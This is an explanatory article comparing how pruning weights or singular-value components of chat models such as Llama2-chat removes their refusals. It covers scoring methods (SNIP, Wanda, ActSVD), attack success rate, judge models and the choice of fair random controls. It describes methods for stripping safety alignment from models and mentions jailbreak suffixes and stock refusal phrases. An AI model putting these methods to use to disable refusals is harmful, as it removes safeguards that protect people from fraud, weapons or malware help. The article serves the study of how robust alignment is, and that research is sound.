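# Safety-Targeted, Low-Singular-Value and Random Pruning of Language Models Compared

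## Weight matrices, pruning and how safety is measured

After safety training, chat models decline most plain requests for help with fraud, weapons or malware. To find which parts of the network produce these refusals, researchers delete a small part of the model and check whether it still refuses. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues did this with Llama2-chat, a family of openly available models from Meta. Removing under 3% of the weights ended nearly all refusals, and the models kept much of their ordinary ability.

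A result like that is hard to interpret alone, because the deleted part may have mattered specifically for safety, or deleting any part of that size might have had the same effect. To find out which, researchers have to delete other parts of equal size, some chosen at random and some because they look small or idle, and compare what the model loses each time. The comparison depends on how they define a part, measure its size, and decide that a model has stopped refusing.

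### What there is to delete

Most of a language model consists of linear layers. A linear layer takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a weight matrix *W* and outputs *y* = *Wx*. Each entry of the matrix is one weight, and the weight in row *i* and column *j* sets how strongly input *j* affects output *i*.

Llama models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks, and each block has seven such matrices. Four belong to attention, which moves information between positions in the text. The query and key matrices determine which earlier positions matter to the current one, the value matrix prepares the information to carry over, and the output matrix writes the result back. The other three (gate, up and down) form the feed-forward part, or MLP, which handles each position separately. Gate and up map the list to a larger set of hidden units, and down maps it back to its original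 length. An attention matrix in Llama2-7B-chat has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so it contains nearly 17 million weights.

Pruning a weight means setting one entry of a weight matrix to zero. Pruning a neuron means removing one hidden unit of the MLP by zeroing its row in the gate matrix, its row in the up matrix and its column in the down matrix. Wei and colleagues, however, use "neuron" to mean a single weight, so their figure of 3% of neurons is 3% of weights.

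A rank component is less easy to picture, because removing one usually changes every weight in the matrix a little. It comes from the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each piece responds to one input direction *v* and writes to one output direction *u*. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The singular value σ, which is never negative, gives the strength of the piece. A two-by-two case is small enough to check by hand:

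$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = 3\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + 1\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 3 and 1. Deleting the component with singular value 1 leaves a matrix whose four entries are all 1.5. An input of (1, 1) still gives (3, 3), but an input of (1, −1) now gives (0, 0) instead of (1, −1), so the layer can no longer produce output in that direction.

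The usual measure of how much a deletion removes is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all entries. For the full matrix it is 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. It always equals the sum of the squared singular values, here 9 + 1, so deleting the weaker component removes 1 out of 10. Setting the top-right weight to zero also removes 1, although it changes only one entry instead of four.

A component with a small singular value can still be important, depending on the inputs the layer receives. Given the inputs (5, −5) and (1, 1), the example matrix produces the outputs (5, −5) and (3, 3), which have lengths of about 7.1 and 4.2. An SVD of these outputs ranks the direction (1, −1) first, although an SVD of the weights ranked it last. Researchers decompose the weights, the layer's outputs on chosen data, or the change that fine-tuning made to the weights, and "small singular value" means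 something different in each case.

### From compression to location

Engineers developed pruning, which sets a fraction of a network's weights to zero, to save memory and, with suitable hardware or software, speed up the model. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports the effect on perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Llama 3.2 1B had a perplexity of 17.7 before pruning. Zeroing 30% of the weights with Wanda, a method that scores each weight by its size and the activity it receives, raised this only to 20.9. At 50%, Wanda raised it to 53.1, while zeroing the smallest weights broke the model, raising perplexity to 2,583.

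Two deletions of the same size can have very different effects, and the ranking of methods can change from one model to the next. On Gemma 3 1B at 30%, deleting the smallest weights did less harm than Wanda (333 against 822), even though Borobia and colleagues describe Wanda as consistently better.

Compression methods score how much each weight matters and remove the least important ones. Wei and colleagues instead computed these scores on examples of one behaviour, removed the highest-scoring weights, and tested whether the behaviour disappeared. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with lesion studies in neuroscience, which infer what a brain region does from what patients lose when it is damaged. The method's advantage over only observing a network's activity is that researchers can alter the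 model and then test it on any input.

### Refusals and calibration data

Safety training usually begins with fine-tuning on example instructions and good answers. Developers often follow this fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answer people prefer. A model trained this way normally responds to a harmful request with an apology and a reason for declining. A jailbreak is any technique that makes the model give the harmful answer anyway.

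Researchers score each weight's role in refusal using example prompts and responses, called calibration data. Wei and colleagues started from AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions. They set aside 100 for testing, gave the other 420 to Llama2-7B-chat and kept the responses that refused, which produced 7,220 prompt-response pairs. For ordinary behaviour, they used 45,874 pairs from a general instruction set after filtering out anything related to safety. Each scoring run used only 128 pairs. They also made a short version of the refusal set that kept only the opening refusal, such as "I am sorry", because those first words largely determine what follows.

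This choice strongly affects what a study can find. Orgad and colleagues also calibrated on AdvBench prompts, but paired them with harmful answers from jailbroken copies of their models. Their scores therefore identify weights that help produce harmful text, rather than weights that help the model refuse.

### Attack success rate and utility

The standard safety measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts on which the model is scored as not refusing. The name is a little misleading, since the plainest version of the test involves no attack at all. Wei and colleagues report three versions:

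- In the vanilla test the model receives the bare request in its normal chat format, with a system prompt.
- In the suffix test the request carries a string of characters optimised beforehand to break refusals.
- In the decoding test the model answers five times with random sampling, and one non-refusal out of five counts as a success.

The decoding figure will be higher for that reason alone. If a model complied one time in five, independently on each try, this test would record a success on 67% of prompts. With 100 test prompts, an ASR near 50% also has a sampling error of about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between two deletions could easily be due to chance.

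Utility is performance on ordinary tasks. Wei and colleagues measure it as average accuracy over six benchmarks of reading comprehension, science questions and common sense. The intact Llama2-7B-chat scores 0.58, while blind guessing would score around 0.375, because three of the benchmarks offer two options and three offer about four. In one set of experiments, Wei and colleagues treat anything above 0.5 as reasonable utility, but a model at 0.5 has lost about two fifths of the intact model's margin over guessing.

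### Searching for refusal phrases

The easiest way to decide whether a response is a refusal is to search it for stock phrases. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) prints a typical list, which includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". A response that contains any of the listed phrases counts as a refusal, and any other response counts as a successful attack. Wei and colleagues scored their pruned models this way.

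Phrase matching works tolerably on an intact model, because safety training makes refusals fairly uniform, but it fails badly on a damaged one. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a Llama model that repeated the word "the" over and over when asked how to synthesise the pesticide parathion, after the researchers had pushed its internal features too far. Phrase matching counted the reply as a successful jailbreak because it contained no refusal phrase.

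An ASR based on phrase matching cannot distinguish a model that has stopped refusing from one that can no longer write coherent English. If a deletion wrecks a model so badly that it answers all 100 test prompts with noise, its ASR is 100%, the same as for a fluent model that complies with everything. Any deletion that is damaging enough will reach that score, wherever in the network it falls, so a random deletion can look as effective as a targeted one. Something close to this happened when Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores without trying to preserve ordinary ability. Refusals vanished, but accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. They note that such removals can impair the model's grammar.

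*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) notes that string matching does not measure whether a reply is coherent or harmful, and also reports a safety score from a second model.

### Using a judge model

A judge model reads the request and the response and gives a verdict. The judge can be a classifier trained for the purpose or a general language model with written instructions. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a judge designed to handle replies that neither refuse nor help. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints its instructions, which tell the judge to state whether the model refused and then rate from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the response was. A refusal scores 0. Otherwise the two ratings combine into a score between 0 and 1, and gibberish should score near 0.

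The choice of scorer can reverse a finding. Orgad and colleagues both removed weights that support harmful answers and disabled refusal. The model then often answered harmful requests with incoherent text. These replies count as a drop in harmfulness because the study scored them with StrongREJECT, whereas phrase matching would have counted all of them as successful attacks.

Judges make errors too. LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, also marked the "the the the" reply as unsafe, while the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark did not. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that judges working from written instructions identify refusals well but overrate empty promises. One gave an average score of 0.961 out of 1 to replies like "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with nothing after them, although its instructions said to treat such replies as harmless. Such a judge could easily overrate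 the harm in a pruned model's reply that starts to comply and then trails off.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight scorers on the same 1,040 responses to an adversarial-suffix attack and compared the results with one annotator's labels. The annotator found 48 successes. Phrase matching missed 7 of these and added 27 that the annotator had rejected, which raised the ASR from 4.6% to 6.5%. The HarmBench classifier undercounted, missing 21 and adding 6. The best of the eight was a language model given explicit criteria and asked for a yes-or-no answer. Wan and colleagues also scored models whose refusal direction had been deleted. The ASR was far higher for these models than under the suffix attack with every scorer, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points. Very large effects therefore seem to show up whichever scorer is used. However,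 the annotator did not label the edited models' responses, which are the kind that matter most here, so it is not known which scorer is most accurate on them.

Smaller differences can change sign when the scorer changes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak whose success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based scorer, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge. Changing the scorer could also reverse a comparison between a targeted and a random deletion.

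Estimates of judges' accuracy vary widely. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on two human-labelled datasets, and StrongREJECT agreed with the labels 89.5% of the time on one of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels and found that four other judges were, on average, barely better than chance. Much of the gap probably comes from the samples, because the labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* cover only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the many easy refusals. The paper explains the failures by noting that attacks distort a model's output and that judges trained on fluent text do poorly on distorted text. Pruning also distorts output, so a judge's accuracy on intact models is weak evidence about its accuracy on pruned ones.

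Researchers can check a judge on their own data. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, had two people rate a sample and found 94.8% agreement with their automated judge. The judge's few mistakes all overstated the attacks' success. Measuring coherence separately also helps. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), which studies deleting a refusal direction from a model's weights, has a language model rate what share of replies are well formed and discards any edit that scores below 70%. Benchmark accuracy is a poor substitute for this check because, on multiple-choice tasks, the usual software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the given options, and the model never has to write a sentence.

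## What each criterion removes

Wei and colleagues choose what to delete using two scores for individual weights, SNIP and Wanda, and one for rank components, ActSVD. They compute each one on refusals to get a safety score and on ordinary instructions to get a utility score. Low-singular-value selection can work without data, and random selection needs no score.

### SNIP

SNIP estimates how much the model's loss would change if one weight were set to zero. For a prompt and a response, the loss is −log *p*(response | prompt), which is high when the model gives the response a low probability. A refusal with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. If zeroing a weight raises the loss on refusals, the model has become less likely to refuse in those words.

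Measuring this directly would take a separate run for every weight, and Llama2-7B-chat has more than six billion weights in its linear layers. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, found a shortcut. They multiply each weight by a switch *c*, which is 1 when the weight is present and 0 when it is gone, and compute how fast the loss changes as *c* moves away from 1. One forward and backward pass gives this rate for all the weights at once. By the chain rule, the rate equals the weight times the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, an equality that *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) spells out. Wei and colleagues use the score in that form:

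$$I(W_{ij}) = \left|\,W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\,\right|$$

This first-order estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as the weight goes from its current value to zero. If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, zeroing it changes the weight by −0.5, so the loss should rise by about 0.1 and the refusal should become less likely. If the gradient is +0.2 instead, the loss should fall by 0.1 and the refusal should become more likely. The weight scores 0.1 in both cases because the formula drops the sign.

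Lee and colleagues dropped the sign because they pruned networks before training, when a connection with a strong effect in either direction was worth keeping for training to adjust. Wei and colleagues prune a finished model and do not retrain it, so this reason does not apply. Their top safety weights may include some whose deletion would make refusals more likely. Wei and colleagues also take the absolute value for each example before averaging, whereas Lee and colleagues average the loss first. A weight whose deletion would raise the loss by 0.1 on half the refusals and lower it by 0.1 on the other half therefore scores 0.1, although its average effect is zero.

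The estimate also considers each weight separately, although pruning removes millions together. Suppose either of two weights is enough to produce a refusal. Shrinking one hardly changes the loss, so both score near zero, but deleting both would end the refusal. SNIP can therefore miss any mechanism with this kind of backup.

### Wanda

Wanda scores each weight using only the layer that contains it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed it for compression and explain it in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* with a unit that has two inputs, *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. If the weights are 1 and 2 and the inputs are 10 and 1, pruning by size would delete the first weight and change the output by 10, while deleting the second would change it by only 2. Pruning by size is a serious problem in language models because, once they reach roughly six billion parameters,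 a few of their internal features are about 100 times larger than the rest.

Wanda therefore multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the input it receives:

$$I(W_{ij}) = |W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2$$

Here *X*ⱼ lists the values of input *j* over all the calibration tokens, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of their squares. Deleting the weight *W*ᵢⱼ alone changes output *i* by *W*ᵢⱼ times input *j* on each token. The sum of the squares of these changes over all the tokens equals the square of the Wanda score.

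When several weights in the same row are deleted, the squared changes add up if the inputs are uncorrelated. If the inputs are correlated, the sum can differ from the actual squared change in the output. For example, if two inputs are always equal and their weights are 1 and −1, their contributions cancel, so deleting both weights doesn't change the output, although each has a substantial score. SparseGPT, an earlier compression method that needs more computation, takes such correlations into account and adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for each deletion. Sun and colleagues show that SparseGPT's score reduces to the square of Wanda's once the correlations and a small stabilising term are dropped.

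Wanda does not measure whether a change in the layer's output affects later parts of the network. A weight can score highly on refusals because it feeds a large signal into a part of the output that has no influence on whether the model refuses. SNIP would give that weight a low score, since the loss would barely change. *Wanda++* (2025) describes later compression scores that add gradients to Wanda's product to capture both effects.

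The two scores also cover different parts of the text. Wei and colleagues compute Wanda only on the response tokens, so the score reflects what the layer does while the model writes a refusal. SNIP's loss also covers only the response, but its gradient runs back through the prompt because attention carries information from the prompt to the response. SNIP can therefore give a high score to a weight that helps the model recognise a harmful request as it processes the prompt, while Wanda can miss that weight.

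A further limitation appears when Wanda is used to tell safety from utility. The weight is the same in both scores, so it cancels from their ratio:

$$\frac{I^{s}_{ij}}{I^{u}_{ij}} = \frac{\|X^{s}_j\|_2}{\|X^{u}_j\|_2}$$

The superscripts *s* and *u* stand for safety and utility data. The ratio depends only on the input *j*, so it is the same for every weight in a column. Wanda can therefore identify input coordinates that are more active during refusals, but it cannot separate the weights in a column that serve refusal from those that serve ordinary text. SNIP can, because it uses a separate gradient for each weight. This may be part of the reason SNIP did slightly better than Wanda in early experiments, after which Wei and colleagues chose it for separating safety from utility.

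### Ranking within rows

Besides a score for each weight, a pruning method needs a rule for which weights to compare. Sun and colleagues rank weights within each row of a matrix and remove the same percentage from every row. In language models, this consistently worked better than ranking across a whole layer, though they saw no such pattern in image classifiers. Wei and colleagues used the same rule for safety-targeted pruning.

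Selecting the same percentage of weights from each row suits compression, but it limits what deleting those weights can reveal about where safety is located in the network. If researchers take the top 5% of safety weights in each row, an attention matrix of Llama2-7B-chat contributes about 205 weights from each of its 4,096 rows, and the other matrices also contribute 5% of their weights. Because this rule spreads the selected weights evenly over the network, their spread is not evidence that safety itself is spread out.

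Wei and colleagues also prune one block at a time and recompute its outputs before moving to the next, so activation-based scores in later blocks reflect the pruning of earlier ones.

### ActSVD

For rank components, Wei and colleagues introduced ActSVD. They collect the inputs that a layer receives during the calibration responses as the columns of a matrix *X*, compute the outputs *WX*, and take the SVD of those outputs. The left singular vectors *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are output directions, ordered by how much of the output lies along them. Keeping only the first *r* of them gives

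$$\widehat{W} = UU^\top W$$

where the columns of *U* are those *r* directions. The matrix *UU*ᵀ is a projection: it keeps the part of any output that lies along the chosen directions and sets the rest to zero.

Among all matrices of rank *r* or less, this one changes the layer's outputs on the calibration data least, in total squared error. The proof is short:

1. If a replacement matrix has rank at most *r*, its outputs on *X* also form a matrix of rank at most *r*.
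2. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the closest matrix of rank *r* to any given matrix comes from keeping its *r* largest singular components. For the outputs *WX*, that closest matrix is *UU*ᵀ*WX*.
3. The replacement *UU*ᵀ*W* produces exactly those outputs, so no other replacement of the same rank can do better.

The remaining squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. Among all ways to delete *k* output directions, deleting the *k* with the largest singular values removes the most output on the calibration data. Safety-targeted selection chooses from these top directions.

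Each rank component in this scheme has the form *uu*ᵀ*W*. The output directions are orthogonal, as in an ordinary SVD of the weights, but the input directions usually are not. A component's position in the list is also a poor guide to how much of *W* it contains, because small weights can produce a large output when the inputs are large.

Wei and colleagues compare ActSVD with two related methods that use less of the data. ASVD scales each input by its typical size before decomposing the weights, so it ignores correlations between inputs. FWSVD scales the weights by a measure of how sensitive the loss is to them. ActSVD uses the full activations but, like Wanda, considers only the layer's own output. Wei and colleagues left out a loss-based score for ranks because differentiating through a projection is technically difficult.

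### Sparing utility by set difference

The weights that matter most for refusals often matter for writing sentences at all. Wei and colleagues therefore rank the weights twice and remove those that score high on safety without scoring high on utility:

$$S(p,q) = S^{s}(q) - S^{u}(p)$$

The first set contains the top *q*% of weights in each row by safety score, the second contains the top *p*% by utility score, and the minus sign means "in the first but not the second". For example, in a row of ten weights with *p* and *q* both at 20, if weights 3 and 7 score highest on safety and weights 7 and 9 score highest on utility, the method deletes only weight 3.

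The number of weights left over shows how much the two rankings agree. With *p* and *q* both at 5 on Llama2-7B-chat, the set difference contained 2.41% of the weights, compared with about 4.75% if the rankings had been unrelated. So just over half of the top safety weights were also top utility weights.

Set difference fully protects a weight just inside the top 5% for utility but gives no protection to one just below the cut-off, even though the two may matter almost equally. It also doesn't weigh the safety benefit against the utility loss. Removing many weights that each contribute little to utility could do considerable harm.

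Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, use a variant to repair vision-language models that ordinary compression has pruned. They find the attention heads that contribute most to safety and, within those heads, restore only the deleted weights that have both high safety scores and moderate utility scores. In Qwen2.5-VL, Wanda pruning at 50% raised the average ASR from 1.9% to 14.5%, and restoring about two in every million of the deleted weights lowered it to 11.0%.

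### Sparing utility by orthogonal projection

Rank components have no simple equivalent of set difference, because the safety directions and the utility directions come from different decompositions and rarely coincide. Wei and colleagues use projections instead. Let Πˢ be the projection onto the top safety directions of a layer's output, and Πᵘ the projection onto its top utility directions. They subtract

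$$\Delta W = (I-\Pi^{u})\,\Pi^{s}\,W$$

from the weight matrix. Reading from right to left, the layer computes its output, Πˢ keeps the part along the safety directions, and *I* − Πᵘ discards whatever of that part lies along the protected utility directions. The original matrix then loses what is left.

The rank of the change to each matrix cannot exceed the number of safety directions or the number of unprotected directions. In one setting for Llama2-7B-chat, Wei and colleagues targeted the top 6 safety directions and protected the top 96 utility directions out of 4,096, so the change had rank 6 at most.

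For any input, the formula keeps the layer's output along the protected directions unchanged, but the output on ordinary text can still change in other directions. Suppose a layer has two output directions, ordinary text produces (10, 0), and the top safety direction lies halfway between the axes. If the first axis is protected, the safety projection turns (10, 0) into (5, 5), and the utility projection then removes the first coordinate, leaving (0, 5). Subtracting this from the original output gives (10, −5). A refusal output of (5, 5) becomes (5, 0), which has half the squared length.

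This edit removes only half of the safety signal and adds an unwanted signal to ordinary text. This side effect disappears when the safety and utility directions are identical or at right angles. At other angles, its size depends on the angle and on how large the ordinary outputs are, so protecting more directions does not necessarily reduce the side effect.

### Three meanings of "low singular value"

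An SVD of the weights ranks directions without using any data. To compress a layer, engineers keep the *r* largest singular values and set the rest to zero, as *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization* (2022) describes. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other matrix of the same rank is closer to the original. *LatentLLM* (2025) derives the remaining error from the discarded singular values.

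Ranking by the weights alone can mislead when some inputs are much larger than others, as in the earlier two-by-two example. *BALF* (2025) also points out this weakness. The weight SVD and ActSVD agree if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally large in every coordinate, but this is unusual in a trained model, so recent compression work tends to target outputs. *Compressing What Matters* (2026) contrasts plain SVD and FWSVD, which minimise error in the weights, with SVD-LLMv2, which minimises error in *WX*.

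The singular values of a layer's outputs depend on the data used to compute them, so a direction that ranks near the bottom for refusals may rank near the top for ordinary text. The outputs also tend to have more singular values near zero than the weights do. *Theoretical Guarantees for Low-Rank Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites numerical evidence that layer outputs are often closer to low rank than the weight matrix is, and *Activation-Informed Pareto-Guided Low-Rank Compression for Efficient LLM/VLM* (2025) makes a similar point about activations. Removing the bottom half of the output directions can therefore do little damage on the chosen data, while removing the bottom half of the weight directions does a lot.

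The third usage concerns the change that training made to a matrix. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, subtract a base model's weights from those of its aligned version and decompose the difference. A low singular value here marks a direction in which alignment changed the layer little, whether the layer itself is strong or weak in that direction. Removing a component of the difference returns the layer to its earlier state along that direction instead of setting it to zero.

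Weight directions with small singular values may still matter for the data a layer processes. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared the input singular directions of weight matrices with the main axes along which the layers' inputs vary. In one matrix of BERT, an older language model, the overlap exceeded 0.5 for directions among both the largest and the smallest singular values, while two random directions in that 768-dimensional space typically overlap by about 0.04. They found similar alignment for small singular values in several MLP matrices of Pythia and Llama models, but not in most of the attention output matrices they examined.

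This alignment is absent before training, which shows that training shaped the directions with small singular values. The inputs could still be small along those directions, because Staats and colleagues match each singular direction with whichever axis fits it best, and the inputs may hardly vary along that axis. Deleting the directions tests more directly whether they matter.

### A layer with three directions

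A small example shows how far these rankings can diverge. Let the weight matrix be

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&0\\0&2&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

so that each input feeds one output, with singular values 4, 2 and 1. During refusals the three inputs have typical sizes of 0.1, 0.5 and 3, and during ordinary text 3, 1 and 0.1. The typical size is the square root of the average square, and the inputs are uncorrelated.

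Multiplying by the weights gives typical outputs of 0.4, 1 and 3 for refusals and 12, 2 and 0.1 for ordinary text. The squared refusal outputs, 0.16, 1 and 9, add up to 10.16, so the third direction accounts for 9 / 10.16, or 88.6%, of the safety output. The same calculation for the weights and for ordinary text gives the following shares.

| Direction deleted | Share of squared norm of *W* | Share of safety output | Share of utility output |
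|---|---|---|---|
| First (singular value 4) | 76.2% | 1.6% | 97.3% |
| Second (singular value 2) | 19.0% | 9.8% | 2.7% |
| Third (singular value 1) | 4.8% | 88.6% | under 0.01% |

Low-singular-value selection on the weights deletes the third direction, because it is the smallest. ActSVD on refusals also puts the third direction first. Orthogonal projection with the top utility direction protected selects it too, and so does set difference if the weights of the whole matrix compete with one another. (Ranking within rows would not work here, since each row has only one weight that is not zero.)

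A researcher who used the smallest singular direction as a harmless comparison would delete the same component in both arms. Both deletions would damage refusals equally, so safety targeting would appear to have achieved nothing even though it had worked. The comparison would fail because low singular value is not a neutral control.

Ranking by outputs is still ambiguous because the result depends on which outputs are used. The third direction has the smallest singular value for the utility outputs, as it does for the weights, but the first direction has the smallest for the safety outputs. Deleting the first direction removes 1.6% of the safety output and 97.3% of the utility output. Two studies could therefore both report removing the least important direction "by singular value" and have opposite effects.

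Ranking the directions by their size in the fine-tuning update can reverse the order again. Suppose the base model had singular values of 3.9, 1.8 and 0.5 along the same three directions, and alignment added 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The third direction then holds 83% of the squared norm of the update but only 4.8% of that of the finished matrix. Removing the smallest component of the update would only change the first singular value from 4 back to 3.9.

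All these percentages measure a layer's output, which is only a proxy for the model's behaviour. Later layers may discard most of a large signal or depend heavily on a small one. The example shows that small weights can produce most of a layer's response to harmful requests, but not that they do so in any real model.

### Kinds of random selection

Random selection avoids the overlap with safety on average, but it can be done in several ways. The simplest is to delete a percentage of the weights at random. Wei and colleagues used this as a baseline when they removed the weights least relevant to safety. Deleting 3% of the weights at random removes about 3% of a matrix's squared norm. In a large matrix, the deleted weights almost certainly form a matrix of full rank, so every output direction changes slightly. Deleting random weights is therefore a poor substitute for deleting a few rank components.

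Ponkshe and colleagues define two controls for directions. "Random-K" selects *k* singular vectors at random from the full decomposition of the alignment update. "Random" replaces the update with a random matrix of the same shape and takes its top *k* singular vectors, so the directions are unrelated to the model.

Random deletions can also be drawn either from the layer's own output directions or from all directions in the output space. Removing *k* of *d* directions by either method removes a share *k*/*d* of the squared output on average, whichever data the researcher uses. In the three-direction example, removing one direction removes an average of one third of the safety output and one third of the utility output. Results vary more when the direction is one of the layer's own, which removes 1.6%, 9.8% or 88.6% of the safety output, a standard deviation of about 39 percentage points.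 A direction drawn from the whole space usually overlaps all three, which lowers the standard deviation to about 25 points.

The gap widens in large layers. Suppose that one of 4,096 singular directions carried 88.6% of the safety output. Deleting 100 singular directions at random would miss the important one in about 98% of trials and remove at least 88.6% of the safety output in the other 2%. Deleting a random 100-dimensional subspace would remove close to 2.4% in almost every trial. A single draw of singular directions would therefore probably look harmless, and it would take many draws to reveal the exception. A fair comparison needs to specify how many draws to make and which quantity to hold equal across them.

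### When safety and utility share a direction

The three-direction example was easy because refusals and ordinary text had different inputs. If the refusal inputs stay at 0.1, 0.5 and 3 but the ordinary inputs change to 0.5, 0.5 and 3, the outputs for ordinary text have typical sizes of 2, 1 and 3, with squares of 4, 1 and 9. Deleting the third direction still removes 88.6% of the safety output, but it also removes 9/14, or 64.3%, of the utility output.

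Orthogonal projection does not solve this problem. The third direction ranks first for both kinds of text, so if the researcher targets the top safety direction and protects the top utility direction, the two projections cancel and nothing is deleted. Targeting the top two safety directions removes only the second direction, which carries 9.8% of the safety output and 7.1% of the utility output. As long as the third direction is protected, deleting other directions can remove at most 11.4% of the safety output.

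Choosing different weights or directions would also fail. Every ordinary input is now at least as large as the matching refusal input, and the inputs are uncorrelated, so whatever matrix the researcher subtracts from *W*, the squared change in output is at least as large on ordinary text as on refusals. The total squared output is 14 for utility and 10.16 for safety, so the share of utility output that changes is always at least 73% of the share of safety output that changes. An edit that alters half of the safety output must therefore alter at least 36% of the utility output.

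If a layer's inputs had the same relative sizes and correlations on both kinds of text, every edit to the layer would change the same share of its output on each. This limit comes from the inputs, so a better score cannot overcome it within that layer. A different layer might still allow a separation, and so might a loss-based score if later layers treat the two outputs differently.

A shared direction can even distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones perfectly. Suppose the third input is always +3 during refusals and always −3 during ordinary text. Its sign would distinguish the two, but Wanda and ActSVD square the values, which makes them equal. Deleting the direction sets both outputs to zero, removing the refusal signal along with whatever the layer contributed to ordinary text.

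## Matching budgets and choosing random controls

To compare safety-targeted, low-singular-value and random deletion, researchers have to delete the same amount each time, but they can measure that amount in several ways, including by rank and by squared norm. If a weight matrix has singular values 10, 5, 2 and 1, deleting any one component lowers the rank by one. However, deleting the largest removes about 77% of the squared norm (100 of 130), while deleting the smallest removes less than 1%.

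| Component deleted | Squared norm removed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest (singular value 1) | 1 | 0.8% |
| Singular value 2 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Singular value 5 | 25 | 19.2% |
| Largest (singular value 10) | 100 | 76.9% |
| One at random, on average | 32.5 | 25% |

If deleting the smallest component does no harm and deleting a random one does some, the reason may simply be that the first removes 0.8% and the second removes 25% on average. The average is also misleading, since no single draw removes 25%. Three of the four possible draws remove less than 20% each, and the fourth removes 76.9%.

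Matching the squared norm is not always possible by deleting whole components. The three smaller components together hold only 23.1% of the total, so deleting all three still removes less than deleting the largest. A researcher can instead shrink the largest component until the change matches the deletion of the other three. Lowering its singular value from 10 to about 4.5 changes the matrix by about 5.5 in that direction, and the square of that change is about 30, the same as for deleting the other three.

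Even then, the layer's output may change by different amounts. Suppose ordinary text produces inputs with typical sizes of 1, 2, 5 and 10 along the four components, from the strongest to the weakest. Each component then contributes an output of typical size 10, so deleting any one of them removes 25% of the squared output, even though the strongest has a hundred times the squared norm of the weakest.

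### What each match can show

Each kind of match rules out a different explanation for a gap in ASR between two deletions.

| Held equal | What a gap in ASR then shows | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | The choice of weights matters, not just how many go | The size of the weights and of their inputs |
| Rank | The choice of directions matters, not just how many go | The norm and output of those directions |
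| Squared norm of the change | The direction of the change matters, not just its size | How much the model's inputs use that direction |
| Change in layer output on stated data | Later layers react more to one change than to another of equal size | Whether those layers serve refusals or all text |
| Utility lost | One deletion harms safety more for the same harm to ordinary tasks | Number of weights, rank and norm |

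Only the last match, on utility, measures specificity directly. If a targeted deletion beats a random one at equal rank but not at equal utility, it probably removed directions that matter for text in general. Matching utility takes more work because researchers don't know in advance how large a deletion will lower accuracy by, say, three points. They have to run each criterion at several deletion sizes and compare the results at the same accuracy loss. Orgad and colleagues do this when they compare models, reporting the largest reduction in harmful answers within an accuracy loss of 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20.

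Deleting the same number of dimensions can cause very different amounts of damage, depending on which ones are removed. *Mask2Shield* (2026) describes a defence that trains models to keep refusing after an attacker prunes them. Deleting the 5% of feed-forward dimensions with the highest safety scores from a defended model produced 18 successful attacks on 313 prompts, while deleting the same number at random produced 2. But only 68% of the replies after targeted deletion were still valid text, so some of the gap may reflect general damage. At 10%, targeted deletion left no valid replies, and the paper does not interpret the attack success rate there as a selective loss of safety.

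Percentages of weights and percentages of rank are not interchangeable. A rank-100 change to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns uses 2.4% of the available rank, but specifying it takes about 809,000 numbers, or 4.8% of the number of entries in the matrix. A study comparing the deletion of weights with the deletion of rank components therefore has to match the two on norm, output or utility.

### Copying the spread over layers

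Two deletions of equal size can also be distributed differently across layers. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Redundancy Pruning*, found that the layers of language models differ greatly in how much pruning they tolerate, and that these differences depend on the pruning score. If a targeted method takes most of its weights from fragile layers while the random control spreads its weights evenly, the comparison can't separate the effect of choosing those layers from the effect of choosing particular weights within them.

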